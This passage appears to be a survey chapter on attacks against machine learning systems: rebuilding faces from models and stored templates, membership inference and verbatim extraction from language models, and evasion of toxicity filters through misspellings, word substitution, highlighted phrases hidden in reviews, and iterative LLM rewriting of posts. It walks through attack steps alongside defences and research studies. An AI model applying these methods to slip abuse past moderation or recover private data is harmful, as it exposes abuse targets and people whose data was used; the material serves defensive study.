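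Offenders can use the same tools, which is the case for making recognition systems harder to fool. A wanted man could wear a pattern that hides him from station cameras. A romance fraudster could alter stolen profile pictures so that a suspicious victim's face search finds nothing. Less reliable face recognition could also delay a search for a missing child.

Altered holiday photographs do little for an offender whose picture the police took in custody, because the police control that reference image. Clothing and makeup could help such a person, but a hood or a surgical mask may work as well for less money. Other people are still at risk when police search with a poor picture of a covered face and treat the result as a lead, as the Gatlin case showed.

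Robustness also benefits ordinary people, such as bank customers who want a face check that impostors can't fool. But the same embedding network can be used in street cameras, so a developer who strengthens it for banks may also make it harder for protesters to avoid being recognised. Deliberately leaving it weak would protect protesters unreliably and expose bank customers to fraud. It is more useful to distinguish between people who ask a system to verify their identity and people whom it identifies without their consent.

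Unlike a network, the law can make that distinction. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation to limit these searches, and Hill reports that Britain's biometrics watchdogs want more laws and a regulator to prevent misuse. Legal limits could also cover people whose unaltered photographs have been online for years. They would do less against a stalker or a company abroad that ignores them, and in those cases an altered photograph may still delay identification.

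## Faces and private text recovered from trained models

Someone who never posts a photo can still have their face in a company's training data or customer database. An attacker may be able to recover such data from a model's answers or from stored embeddings. The people exposed may not know that the model exists.

### A face rebuilt from a name

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, rebuilt recognisable faces from a face recognition model, starting with only a person's name. For any picture, the model returned a confidence score for each of the 40 people it knew. Their attack, called model inversion, starts from a blank picture *x* and looks for the one that minimises

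c(x) = 1 − f_name(x)

where f_name(x) is the model's score for the named person, between 0 and 1. As in an evasion attack, a program uses gradients to adjust the pixels step by step. There is no limit on the change, because the attacker wants the picture itself.

The researchers trained three small neural networks on seven black-and-white photographs of each person. The simplest had no hidden layers. It stored one weight per pixel for each person, multiplied the pixels by these weights and added up the results. If *w_k* is the list of weights for person *k*, the gradient of that person's score is

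f_k · (w_k − Σ_j f_j w_j)

This is the difference between the person's weights and a weighted average of everyone's. Because there is one weight per pixel, the person's weights form a rough picture of what distinguishes them from the other 39 people. The attack took 1.4 seconds on average.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested the results by showing online workers a rebuilt face and five photographs. The workers picked the matching photograph or answered that none matched. For the simplest network, 75% of all answers were correct, and workers identified the person up to 87% of the time when that person was among the five. The most skilled workers reached almost 95%. Guessing would have been right about one time in six. The other two networks produced blurrier faces, and workers did worse with them.

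These conditions favoured the attacker, who had full access to a small model trained on uniform pictures. An attacker who saw only the scores would have to estimate the gradients from many queries. This took about a minute for the simplest network but would have taken 50 to 80 days for the others. The method also works only on models that give a separate score for each named person, whereas most face recognition systems today compare embeddings.

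*The Secret Revealer* describes an attack that also works on deep networks. It uses a generative model trained to produce realistic faces, so the search no longer ends in meaningless patterns of pixels. But the model can produce a convincing face of the wrong person, so a realistic result doesn't prove a good likeness.

### Faces rebuilt from stored embeddings

A template is an embedding that a system stores as a reference. Many operators keep templates instead of photographs, partly for privacy, because nobody can recognise a person from a list of 512 numbers. But an image generator can turn those numbers back into a face, so a leaked template database can expose customers' faces.

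*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) used a generator that produces faces from its own kind of embedding. The researchers ran public photographs through both the generator's network and the target system, then trained a small network to translate the target's embeddings into the generator's. The attacker must be able to submit pictures to the target system and obtain their embeddings, but doesn't need to know how the system works internally.

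The researchers rebuilt faces from the templates of 1,000 people whom the translating network had never seen, and tested them on four public face recognition models, which on average accepted 83.7% of the faces rebuilt from one system's templates and 77.2% of those from another's. Without the translation step, the rates were 7.5% and 6.2%. The false accept rate was a lenient 1%, and the original photographs were high quality. With small news photographs, the average for the first system fell to 63.3%.

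An attacker can also work without a leaked template. *Breaking High Confidence* produced its faces from similarity scores alone. Each score reveals a little about where the stored embedding lies, and 100 scores per person were enough to fool Amazon's Rekognition at a confidence of 99 out of 100, the level Amazon recommends for law enforcement. The faces would be useful for impersonation, but they would not reveal anyone's appearance because they did not resemble their targets. The researchers submitted them directly as files, so the attack did not have to get past a camera or a liveness check.

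An attacker may not know which system produced a stolen template. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, trained one tool on templates from five kinds of face recognition model and tested it on seven models it had not seen. Matchers accepted the faces it produced an average of 40% more often than those from earlier methods. Splitting templates between servers offers only partial protection. Han and colleagues used less than 30% of a template's numbers to produce faces that ArcFace accepted 32.5% of the time.

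People can't change their face after a leak the way they can change a password. Template protection tries to solve part of this problem by transforming each face template with a secret specific to the user. After a leak, the operator can change the secret and compute a new template from the same face. This doesn't help if the attacker has already rebuilt the face, because other systems may accept the reconstruction.

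Han and colleagues tested three protection schemes on templates from a system that already hides visual details of the photographs. They trained their attack on protected templates and measured how often two matchers accepted the rebuilt faces:

| Template protection | Accepted by ArcFace | Accepted by MobileFace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 98.3% |
| PolyProtect | 15.4% | 50.3% |
| SlerpFace | 15.4% | 79.4% |
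| MLP-Hash | 71.6% | 82.1% |

The MLP-Hash result is probably too pessimistic because the researchers used the same secret for everyone, while the scheme is meant to give each user a different one. Stronger protection also has drawbacks. Han and colleagues write that older schemes based on hashing or encryption need a lot of computation and make recognition less accurate, so more honest customers would fail the check.

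### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a model's training data included a particular record. The answer can itself be sensitive, for instance if all the records came from an addiction clinic. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the attack and tested it on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, using data that included hospital discharge records. The attacker trains imitations of the target model on known records, then trains another model to distinguish the imitations' outputs on their own training records from their outputs on other records.

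The attack exploits overfitting, where a model performs better on its training records than on new ones. If a classifier labels 99% of its training records correctly but only 85% of new ones, an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the label is right will flag 99% of members and 85% of non-members. The attacker's advantage, 14 percentage points, equals the gap in accuracy. Confidence scores reveal more, because the classifier may label both a training record and a new one correctly but score the first 0.99 and the second only 0.80. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that hospital models are especially vulnerable, because training on small groups of patients often leads to overfitting.

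Large language models overfit less to individual records because developers train them on enormous collections, often in a single pass. To find out how well a strong attack could work on them, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on random halves of large text collections. Some of the models had therefore seen any given text and others had not. The attack measures the target model's error ℓ in predicting the text and compares it with the errors of both groups:

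Λ = p(ℓ | text in the training data) / p(ℓ | text not in the training data)

A high ratio suggests that the target model trained on the text. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the attack stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions. When they trained a small model on half as much text but went through it twice, AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744, so repetition made the training data easier to detect.

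In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data, to test 18 attacks that try to identify training texts. They matched the training texts with unseen texts of similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar date and quality. The best attacks reached an average AUC of only 0.68, though they detected collections of maths problems much more easily than other text. Without the matching, AUC shifted by up to 0.42. An attack may therefore appear to detect training data when it is only distinguishing two kinds of text, such as old and new articles.

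### Passages repeated word for word

Extraction recovers the training text itself. The attacker may give a language model the start of a passage and check whether the model continues it word for word, or generate a lot of text and use membership inference to pick out likely training data. Early attacks recovered hundreds of exact passages, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that models memorise more if they are larger or if a passage is repeated in the training data, and that a longer opening recovers more of the memorised text.

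A model can continue a passage correctly without having memorized it, because common phrases are predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some written later. It reproduced the next ten tokens (words or parts of words) for about 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the others, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. A published extraction method, which searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a known quotation, also succeeded with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made long after the model's training ended.

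Long passages are stronger evidence of memorization than short ones. In 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked commercial models to continue the openings of well-known books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which both now have successors, reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, but most attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel probably appears many times in training data, in full or in quotations, so these rates can't be applied to a private email that appears once.

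### Text rebuilt from embeddings

Search tools and chatbots often store embeddings of documents to find relevant passages. Some companies keep only the embeddings, assuming that nobody can turn them back into text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested this assumption on two commercial embedding models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* Their program guesses the text, computes the embedding of its guess, and corrects the guess based on how that embedding differs from the stored one. It makes up to five corrections.

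One test used 800 health-related prompts and 800 general ones, each 60 to 80 characters long. From embeddings made with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a program recovered 47.4% of the health-related prompts and 24.5% of the general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces at the ends. For Mistral's model, the rates were 31.6% and 18.5%. The health prompts were questions and instructions, not medical records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to guess. But a person's question about a symptom can also be private, and a stolen database might contain thousands of them.

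### What privacy protection costs, and for whom

Giving less detailed answers is the easiest protection. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the confidence scores to steps of 0.05, their black-box attack no longer produced a recognisable face. Users who only need a name lose little, but an examiner comparing two close candidates may need the exact scores. *Breaking High Confidence* points out that employees with access to the raw scores could still carry out its attack. Hiding the scores also doesn't remove overfitting, which an attacker can exploit with labels alone.

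Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in a single record, and *M* a training method that involves chance. For every set *S* of possible results, the method must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 1, a membership test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can detect at most 2.7% of members. Practical versions usually add a small extra term to this limit. To provide this protection, the training program limits the size of each record's gradient (clipping) and adds random noise. The model then learns less from every record and usually becomes less accurate.

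Differential privacy often reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. A model tends to make larger errors on people unlike most of its training data, so their records have larger gradients and clipping removes more of what the model could have learned from them. The noise also matters more when there are few records to average it out. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives both effects mathematically. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed the unequal loss of accuracy in 2019, according to *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026). *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) mentions that women can lose more accuracy than men, but also cites later work suggesting that developers can avoid the unfairness by tuning the training settings well.

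Small groups also tend to be more exposed when there is no protection. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that membership inference worked best on the smallest subgroups in every dataset and model tested. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) measured how much a model revealed about a single test record, expressed as a minimum value of ε. This was 1.145 for a record from a minority group and 0.043 for one from the majority, or factors of about 3.1 and 1.04 in the formula. The experiment used coloured handwritten digits, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not harm to people. A defence that removed easily memorised records removed more from the minority groups, and the model became less accurate for those groups.

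Group membership explains only part of the risk. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) describes an audit of medical imaging models in which a few patients accounted for most of the exposure. Some groups were over-represented among these patients, partly because of group size. A patient with an unusual scan may be exposed whatever their group. Differential privacy limits the difference in risk between groups, but *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) reports that some difference remains.

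### Proving that a company used your data

People can also use these methods to investigate whether a company trained a model on their data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an ordinary membership test would not be convincing evidence in court. The accuser would have to show that the test rarely flags data the model has not seen. To measure this properly, they would need to retrain the model without their data, which an outsider can't do. They could try the test on newer texts instead, but these may differ in topic and wording, which distorted the unmatched results in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

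Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag records that only resemble a training record. A company accused of training on someone's record could therefore reply that its model had learned from a similar one. Pooling weak signals from many records makes detection much easier, according to *Excess Separability* (2026), but this helps a newspaper with thousands of articles more than a patient with one record.

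A writer can get better evidence by adding a random nine-digit number to an article before publication and later checking how well a model predicts it compared with all the other possible numbers. If the model wasn't trained on the article, the probability that the real number ranks in the top *k* of *N* possibilities is at most *k/N*. A place in the top 1,000 out of a billion would therefore happen by chance at most one time in a million. The writer can't add such a number to copies that a company has already collected, and the company might remove it from new ones.

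Zhang and colleagues also accept extracting a long passage from a model as proof that the model was trained on it, because a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court ruled that memorised works in a model and the copies it produces can both infringe copyright. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote about it. Most people's data will never appear in a long, recognisable passage, so a legal right to ask what a company holds may help them more. Differential privacy would make proof even harder to obtain. Albert and colleagues similarly warn that defences can obstruct outside investigators.

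### Harm outside the laboratory

There seems to be no public record of a criminal using model inversion, template reconstruction or membership inference against a private person. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership inference is a threat only under strict and often improbable conditions. If a dataset covers only some of the people who fit a description, for example, a person can plausibly deny that the matching record is theirs. But the review accepts that showing someone was in a dataset about addiction treatment can violate their privacy even if nothing else about them is revealed.

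The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because victims would be unlikely to notice an attack. An attacker's queries can look like ordinary use, and a stolen template database can be copied and processed elsewhere. Criminals may also have easier options, since a breach that exposes templates may expose names and photographs too. Reconstruction adds the most harm when a company has deleted the photographs but kept unprotected templates, believing that this made its customers safe.

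## Toxicity filters that miss altered abuse

Toxicity filters score comments for rudeness and abuse, so that a website can block the worst ones or send them to a moderator. Perspective, a filter from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, is among the best known. Its developers asked panels of ten people to rate millions of comments and trained a model on the ratings. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day by 2021.

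Perspective was easy to fool. In February 2017, soon after its demonstration page opened, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, disguised the insults in nine of the page's sample phrases by doubling or swapping letters, or by putting dots or spaces between them. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89% for toxicity, but only 17% with "stuipd". The average across the nine phrases fell from 85% to 14%, although anyone could still read the insults.

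The researchers also added the word "not" to the same phrases. A comment that called some people "not stupid and ignorant" still scored 84%, and the nine negated phrases averaged 76%. Perspective evidently relied more on insulting words than on a comment's meaning. It therefore missed abuse when the insults were altered, and it gave high scores to harmless comments that contained familiar insults.

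A misspelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others too. A harasser would only have to find it once and could then share it.

### Replacing words one at a time

A spelling checker can undo many misspellings, so researchers also developed attacks that replace whole words with others of similar meaning. A well-known example is TextFooler, a black-box attack that needs only a classifier's scores. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) tested it on several kinds of text classifier.

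Suppose somebody wants to post "What a silly idea from a clueless committee" on a site that blocks comments scoring 0.5 or more, and the filter gives it 0.81. (All scores in this example are invented.) The attack program first measures how much each word contributes, by deleting it and scoring the rest:

influence of a word = f(comment) − f(comment without the word)

Removing "clueless" lowers the score to 0.45, so that word has an influence of 0.36. "Silly" has an influence of 0.20, and the other words hardly matter. The program starts with "clueless" and proposes replacements that have a similar meaning and fit the grammar. It discards any that move the embedding of the whole sentence too far, then scores the rest. "Hapless" lowers the score the most, to 0.58, which is still too high, so the program keeps the change and moves on to "silly". Replacing that with "poor" lowers the score to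 0.44, the label changes to acceptable, and the program stops.

Going word by word keeps the search short. For a 20-word comment with ten possible replacements per word, the program needs at most 221 scores: one for the original, 20 for the deletions and 200 for the replacements.

The finished comment, "What a poor idea from a hapless committee", is also milder than the original. If a replacement makes an insult milder, the filter may be right to let it through. Jin and colleagues reported that their attack preserved meaning, but Hauser, Meng and colleagues disagreed in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021). They had people judge individual replacements from four word-substitution attacks on BERT, a widely used language network, and estimated that between 96% and 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. Most of the altered texts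 were therefore not adversarial examples, because a person would not have given them the original label either. Training on similar texts and adding a processing step reduced the success rate of the best attacks to below 5%.

### White-box attacks on four classifiers

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked toxicity classifiers with full access to their inner workings. They trained BERT and a related network, RoBERTa, on human-written comments from Jigsaw and machine-generated statements about minority groups from ToxiGen. Their attack used gradients to choose replacement words, and they ran it on 7,400 texts for each classifier.

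| Network | Training texts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Jigsaw | 67.9% |
| RoBERTa | Jigsaw | 32.6% |
| BERT | ToxiGen | 69.1% |
| RoBERTa | ToxiGen | 60.8% |

The paper's more dramatic headline claim is that such attacks can reduce accuracy to nearly zero, with figures between 0.06% and 0.21%. But the researchers measured this accuracy only on texts where the attack had already succeeded, so it had to be close to zero. RoBERTa classified about 94% of ordinary Jigsaw comments correctly. If every successful attack turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model would still have been right on about 62% of all the attacked comments.

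The Jigsaw results are also weak evidence of how much abuse gets through. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic, so at least 4,443 of the attack's 5,026 successes against BERT made a harmless comment look toxic. In one example, changing "USA" to "us" in a complaint about the immigration system was enough. A harasser has no reason to make their own posts look toxic. About half the ToxiGen texts were toxic, so those results are better evidence of evasion.

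Furniturewala and Zubiaga then looked for the parts of each network that the attack exploited. BERT and RoBERTa each have 144 attention heads, small units that pass information between the words of a text. Switching off the two most vulnerable heads restored much of the lost accuracy on altered comments and lowered accuracy on the ordinary mix of Jigsaw comments by less than one percentage point.

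This repair looks cheap because so few of the comments were toxic. With RoBERTa, it cost 1.67 points of accuracy on unaltered text when 10% of the comments were toxic and 36.88 points when 90% were. If *a* is the loss on toxic comments and *b* the loss on harmless ones, then

0.1a + 0.9b = 1.67

0.9a + 0.1b = 36.88

which gives *a* ≈ 41 and *b* ≈ −3. The repaired filter missed about 41 more of every 100 ordinary toxic comments. The same calculation for altered comments suggests that it recovered nearly all the harmless ones and almost none of the toxic ones. On this collection, the repair mainly made the filter more lenient, which does nothing for the people whom the abuse targets.

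The paper also breaks down the repair's effect by the group a text mentions. For the BERT classifier on Jigsaw comments, the repair restored 49.7 points of accuracy on texts about Black people and 90.0 points on texts about Hindus. These figures do not show how often attacks succeeded on texts about either group. The figure for Hindus rests on fewer than 30 altered texts, and the paper does not give the exact number. If there were 20, then 18 correct answers would fit a true rate anywhere between about 70% and 97%. The repair restored 67.1 points overall, so the lower figure for Black people may indicate that harmless comments mentioning them were more likely to stay wrongly flagged.

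Few harassers have access to the inner workings of a platform's filter. Attacks built on these four classifiers fooled Llama Guard 2, a larger safety model from Meta, at most 15% of the time. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked Llama Guard 2 directly, they succeeded with 80% of the texts. Anyone can download that model, so attackers would have the access they need for a direct attack if a platform used it unchanged.

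### Abuse that people can read and filters miss

A harasser needs to get abuse past the filter while keeping it readable to a person. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, June 2026) presented an attack designed to do this. It scatters the words of a short abusive phrase through a friendly review of a hotel or film and makes them stand out visually, for instance by highlighting them. A reader notices the emphasised words and joins them up, while a text filter processes all the words in order, and most of them are praise.

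The researchers asked 120 people to compare 108 visual formats, then asked another 250 to find and type out the phrases hidden in the 21 most promising. Readers recognised the phrase 92% of the time in the best format. Moderation systems rarely caught it, even when the attacker had only one attempt. The table gives detection rates for hateful phrases.

| Moderation system | Plain phrase | Phrase hidden in a review |
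|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 77.9% | 1.5% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 86.8% | 11.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 11.8% |

Participants knew to look for harmful content, so someone scrolling through reviews would probably notice less of it. But guessing does not explain the result, because other participants who got the same warning and saw only harmless texts reported harmful content about 3% of the time.

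Older attacks succeeded much less often in the same study. Misspelling and word-substitution programs got past Perspective about 32% of the time, but Perspective already missed 6% to 38% of the plain phrases, depending on the type of harm. They got past GPT-4o 8% to 10% of the time, and GPT-4o already missed up to 11% of the plain phrases. The alterations therefore added little. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), by contrast, reports that Perspective had not improved significantly since 2017. Its main experiments concern negated insults, so Perspective may now handle misspellings better but still have trouble with the word "not".

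### Rewriting a post until it gets through

People who post forbidden content often revise it after a filter blocks it. In August 2026, Jian, Cui and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published *EvoHarmBench*, a test that imitates this behaviour. They collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on real platforms until users reported them. The posts covered abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that lures users elsewhere. Their writers had replaced characters with similar-sounding ones, split characters into parts, or used metaphors and slang.

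The researchers sorted the posts into 229 clusters with similar meanings and tricks. For each cluster, one language model rewrote the posts according to a shared strategy, and the moderation system under test judged the results. Another step compared each new version with the original. The score of a strategy was

(1/n) Σ b · c

where *n* is the number of posts, *b* is 1 if the rewritten post got past the moderator and 0 if it did not, and *c* measures how clearly the harmful meaning remained. A rewrite that escaped by becoming harmless earned little or nothing. The program then used the moderator's explanations to propose a better strategy, kept it only if the score rose, and repeated this for 12 rounds.

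Seven leading language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed an average of 38.4% of the original human-written posts. After 12 rounds of rewriting, they missed 80.3%, with most of the increase coming in the first few rounds. Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, but the models still missed an average of 62.5% of rewritten abusive posts, ranging from 46.8% for GPT-5.5 to 78.6% for GLM 5.1.

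Every post in the collection had already passed a real platform's moderation, so 38.4% is not a typical miss rate. The rewritten posts seem to have kept their meaning. In a sample of 438 rewrites that had passed moderation, people judged 81% to be harmful, including many that the automatic comparison had rejected. Jian and colleagues did not measure false positives, so a moderator that blocked every post would have had a perfect result.

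The choice of rewriting model also made a large difference. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers' usual rewriting model succeeded 73% of the time. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 12% of the time, mostly because it refused, answered with warnings or wrote harmless versions. Developers of general-purpose language models can therefore make this kind of abuse harder, although a determined harasser can choose a less cautious model or rewrite the text by hand.

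### Harmless speech that filters flag

Toxicity filters also wrongly flag harmless comments, and they flag some people's more often than others'. Much of the evidence concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review the research in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate speech collections were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets.

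Part of the problem is the labels. Labellers were significantly less likely to call tweets offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect the tweet's author probably used. In a later experiment, labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A filter trained on such labels reproduces these judgements when it scores comments.

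Words for minority groups can raise a score in the same way, because they appear so often in abuse. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. In one test they took sentences that mentioned a majority group and replaced only the word for that group with a word for a minority. The word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, only half of which were toxic. The services also wrongly flagged people who argued against hate speech and people who used a reclaimed slur among themselves. Words for Latino and Asian people, however, had little effect on most services, and OpenAI's service appeared the least biased overall.

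Context can reverse the meaning of an insult. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective rated a significant number of prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Many drag queens trade mock insults with friends, partly to practise dealing with real hostility. In another test, four systems correctly classified only 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, although they classified swearing for emphasis almost perfectly. Training data contain plenty of ordinary swearing but few friendly uses of a slur within one community.

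The problem has not gone away, but the size of the dialect penalty in the newest systems is uncertain. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a popular open model gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high, on average, as text in standard American English. A ratio of averages does not show how many harmless posts would cross a cut-off, and the model dates from 2020. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that text resembling African American English still attracts a disproportionate number of flags. It adds that developers use toxicity filters to clean the training data of language models, and that these filters remove this dialect disproportionately. Later models then have fewer harmless examples to learn from. (Detectors of AI-written text may misjudge another group, non-native writers.)

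Filters may also give less protection to the people they silence too often. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on pairs of similarly worded texts, one harmful and one harmless. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than individual native speakers at telling the harmful text from the harmless one. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. One system had its highest rates of false positives and misses in the same language. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells online safety tools, but the tests used public collections.

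Reporting only a filter's false positive rate can hide its failure to catch abuse. A filter that recognises almost nothing in a language also flags almost nothing, so its false positive rate is very low even though users still see nearly all the abuse. The harm can go far beyond insults. Amnesty International reported that during the conflict in northern Ethiopia, Meta's moderation failed to deal properly with posts targeting the Tigrayan community.

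### Choosing a cut-off

Most moderation services return a score, and the website chooses the cut-off above which it removes a comment or sends it to a moderator. A lower cut-off keeps more abuse from reaching its targets, but it also removes more harmless comments.

In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, two services were at opposite extremes on a large collection of public comments. Google's text moderation missed only 1.8% of the toxic comments but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones, while Perspective missed 20.9% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. At these rates, on a site with 1,000 comments, 50 of them toxic, Google's service would let about one toxic comment through and flag about 555 harmless ones. Perspective would let about ten through and flag about 31. The services use different models, so the gap isn't only due to where each sets its cut-off for flagging a comment. But an operator who moves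 the cut-off on a single model faces the same trade-off between missing toxic comments and flagging harmless ones.

In principle, a platform could choose the cut-off by comparing the two harms. Let *S* be the harm of silencing a harmless comment, *A* the harm of leaving an abusive one online, and *p* the probability that the comment is abusive. Removal does less expected harm when

p > S / (S + A)

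If leaving an abusive comment online is four times as bad as removing a harmless one, the platform should remove comments with a probability of abuse above 0.2. If both errors are equally bad, the cut-off should be 0.5. This calculation doesn't determine how bad each error is, and the two errors harm different people. Someone who receives threats would probably choose a much lower cut-off than someone whose posts keep getting removed.

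The same rule can also be stricter for one group of speakers, because a score may not mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose a filter inflates the scores of comments in African American English by a factor of 1.8, the average that Ghimire measured. A comment in that dialect with a 12.5% chance of being abusive would score 0.225 and be removed, while an equally risky comment in standard English would score 0.125 and stay.

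A more lenient cut-off for that dialect would correct this example. But Sabadin and colleagues point out that making a filter less sensitive to a dialect also leaves its speakers less protected, since some of the abuse they receive is in the same dialect. The platform would also have to guess each writer's dialect, and harassers could imitate whichever one had the more lenient cut-off.

Stricter settings also work poorly against deliberate evasion. The altered insults in Hosseini and colleagues' experiment scored between 2% and 20%, but Perspective gave most random or misspelled words a score of 34%. A cut-off low enough to catch the disguised insults would also have blocked ordinary typing errors. Yang and colleagues found that changing the cut-off gave little protection against phrases hidden in reviews.

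Lowering the cut-off can still help when a model ranks texts well but its operator has set the cut-off too high. On the ToxiGen statements, which rarely contain obvious insults, Perspective scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a harmless one 83% of the time. But at the cut-off used in the audit, it missed 75% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. A site with many such posts could use a lower cut-off, but it would need labelled examples from its own users to check this. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give their customers better guidance on setting cut-offs.

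### Training, normalisation and human review

Adversarial training adds altered texts with the correct labels to the training data. It worked fairly well on ToxiGen, where Furniturewala and Zubiaga raised accuracy on the altered texts from almost zero to 45% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa without making the classifiers worse on ordinary text. On Jigsaw comments, the same method lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. The test texts came from attacks on the original classifiers, and an attacker who could query the retrained ones might find new replacements that fool them.

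Jian and colleagues trained three smaller models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform and ran the rewriting attack against them. The attack's success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one model, barely changed for another and rose slightly for the third. Training on past posts apparently does little to stop someone who keeps rewriting theirs. A platform that continually retrains on user reports would also have to guard against false reports meant to poison the filter.

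Text normalisation cleans up a comment before the filter scores it, for example by correcting spelling and removing dots between letters. It needs little computing power and should stop many of the tricks from 2017, but Hosseini and colleagues warned that spell checking may cause more false alarms. A checker based on standard English could also turn a dialect word or a person's name into something offensive. Normalisation does less against phrases whose highlighted words are scattered through a review, because removing the highlighting leaves the words in their misleading order. Yang and colleagues noted that even if a platform strips out colour and formatting, capital letters alone could make the phrase visible to about 80% of readers. A filter that examined a picture of the finished post would have the same visual cues as a reader, but it would need more computing power for every post.

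Misspellings may also be a small part of what filters miss. Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of hateful texts that the five services had let through and attributed at most 3% of the errors to unusual spelling. Between 19% and 28% involved hate expressed indirectly, for example through stereotypes or irony. Their collections did not consist of deliberate evasions, so spelling tricks are probably more common where users are trying to beat a filter. Even there, restoring every altered word to its standard spelling would not help a filter detect indirect abuse.

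Human moderators can recognise irony and friendly insults, and Jigsaw itself advises against fully automatic moderation. Many sites send moderators only the comments that score close to the cut-off. This helps people whose harmless posts fall in that range, but abuse that evades the filter scores low and reaches a moderator only if somebody reports it, usually after the target has read it. Human review is therefore a better remedy for wrongful removal than for missed abuse. To correct wrongful removals, a platform has to tell people that it removed their comment, let them appeal, and show the moderator the surrounding conversation.

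Reviewers have their own biases, as the labelling experiments with African American English showed, and the work can harm them. Hartmann and colleagues describe severe mental health problems among outsourced moderators, some of whom earn as little as $1.80 an hour. A stricter cut-off leaves less abuse for users to find but gives these workers more harmless posts to check.

A platform can also limit repeated attempts. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily suspending users after several blocked comments, which would slow down anyone who relies on trial and error. Suspensions would not stop a disguise that works the first time, and they would most affect people whose ordinary speech a filter keeps flagging. Counting only the blocked comments that a moderator has confirmed as abusive would avoid penalizing those people, but it would require more work from moderators.

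Sites that use Perspective must now make these choices again. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will stay active until 31 December 2026 and that its operators will not offer direct help with migration. A site can't assume its old cut-off will suit a new filter, because a score of 0.7 from one model may correspond to 0.4 from another. Before switching, it could score a sample of its own past comments with the new filter and count the missed abuse and the wrongly flagged comments separately for each dialect and language its users write in.

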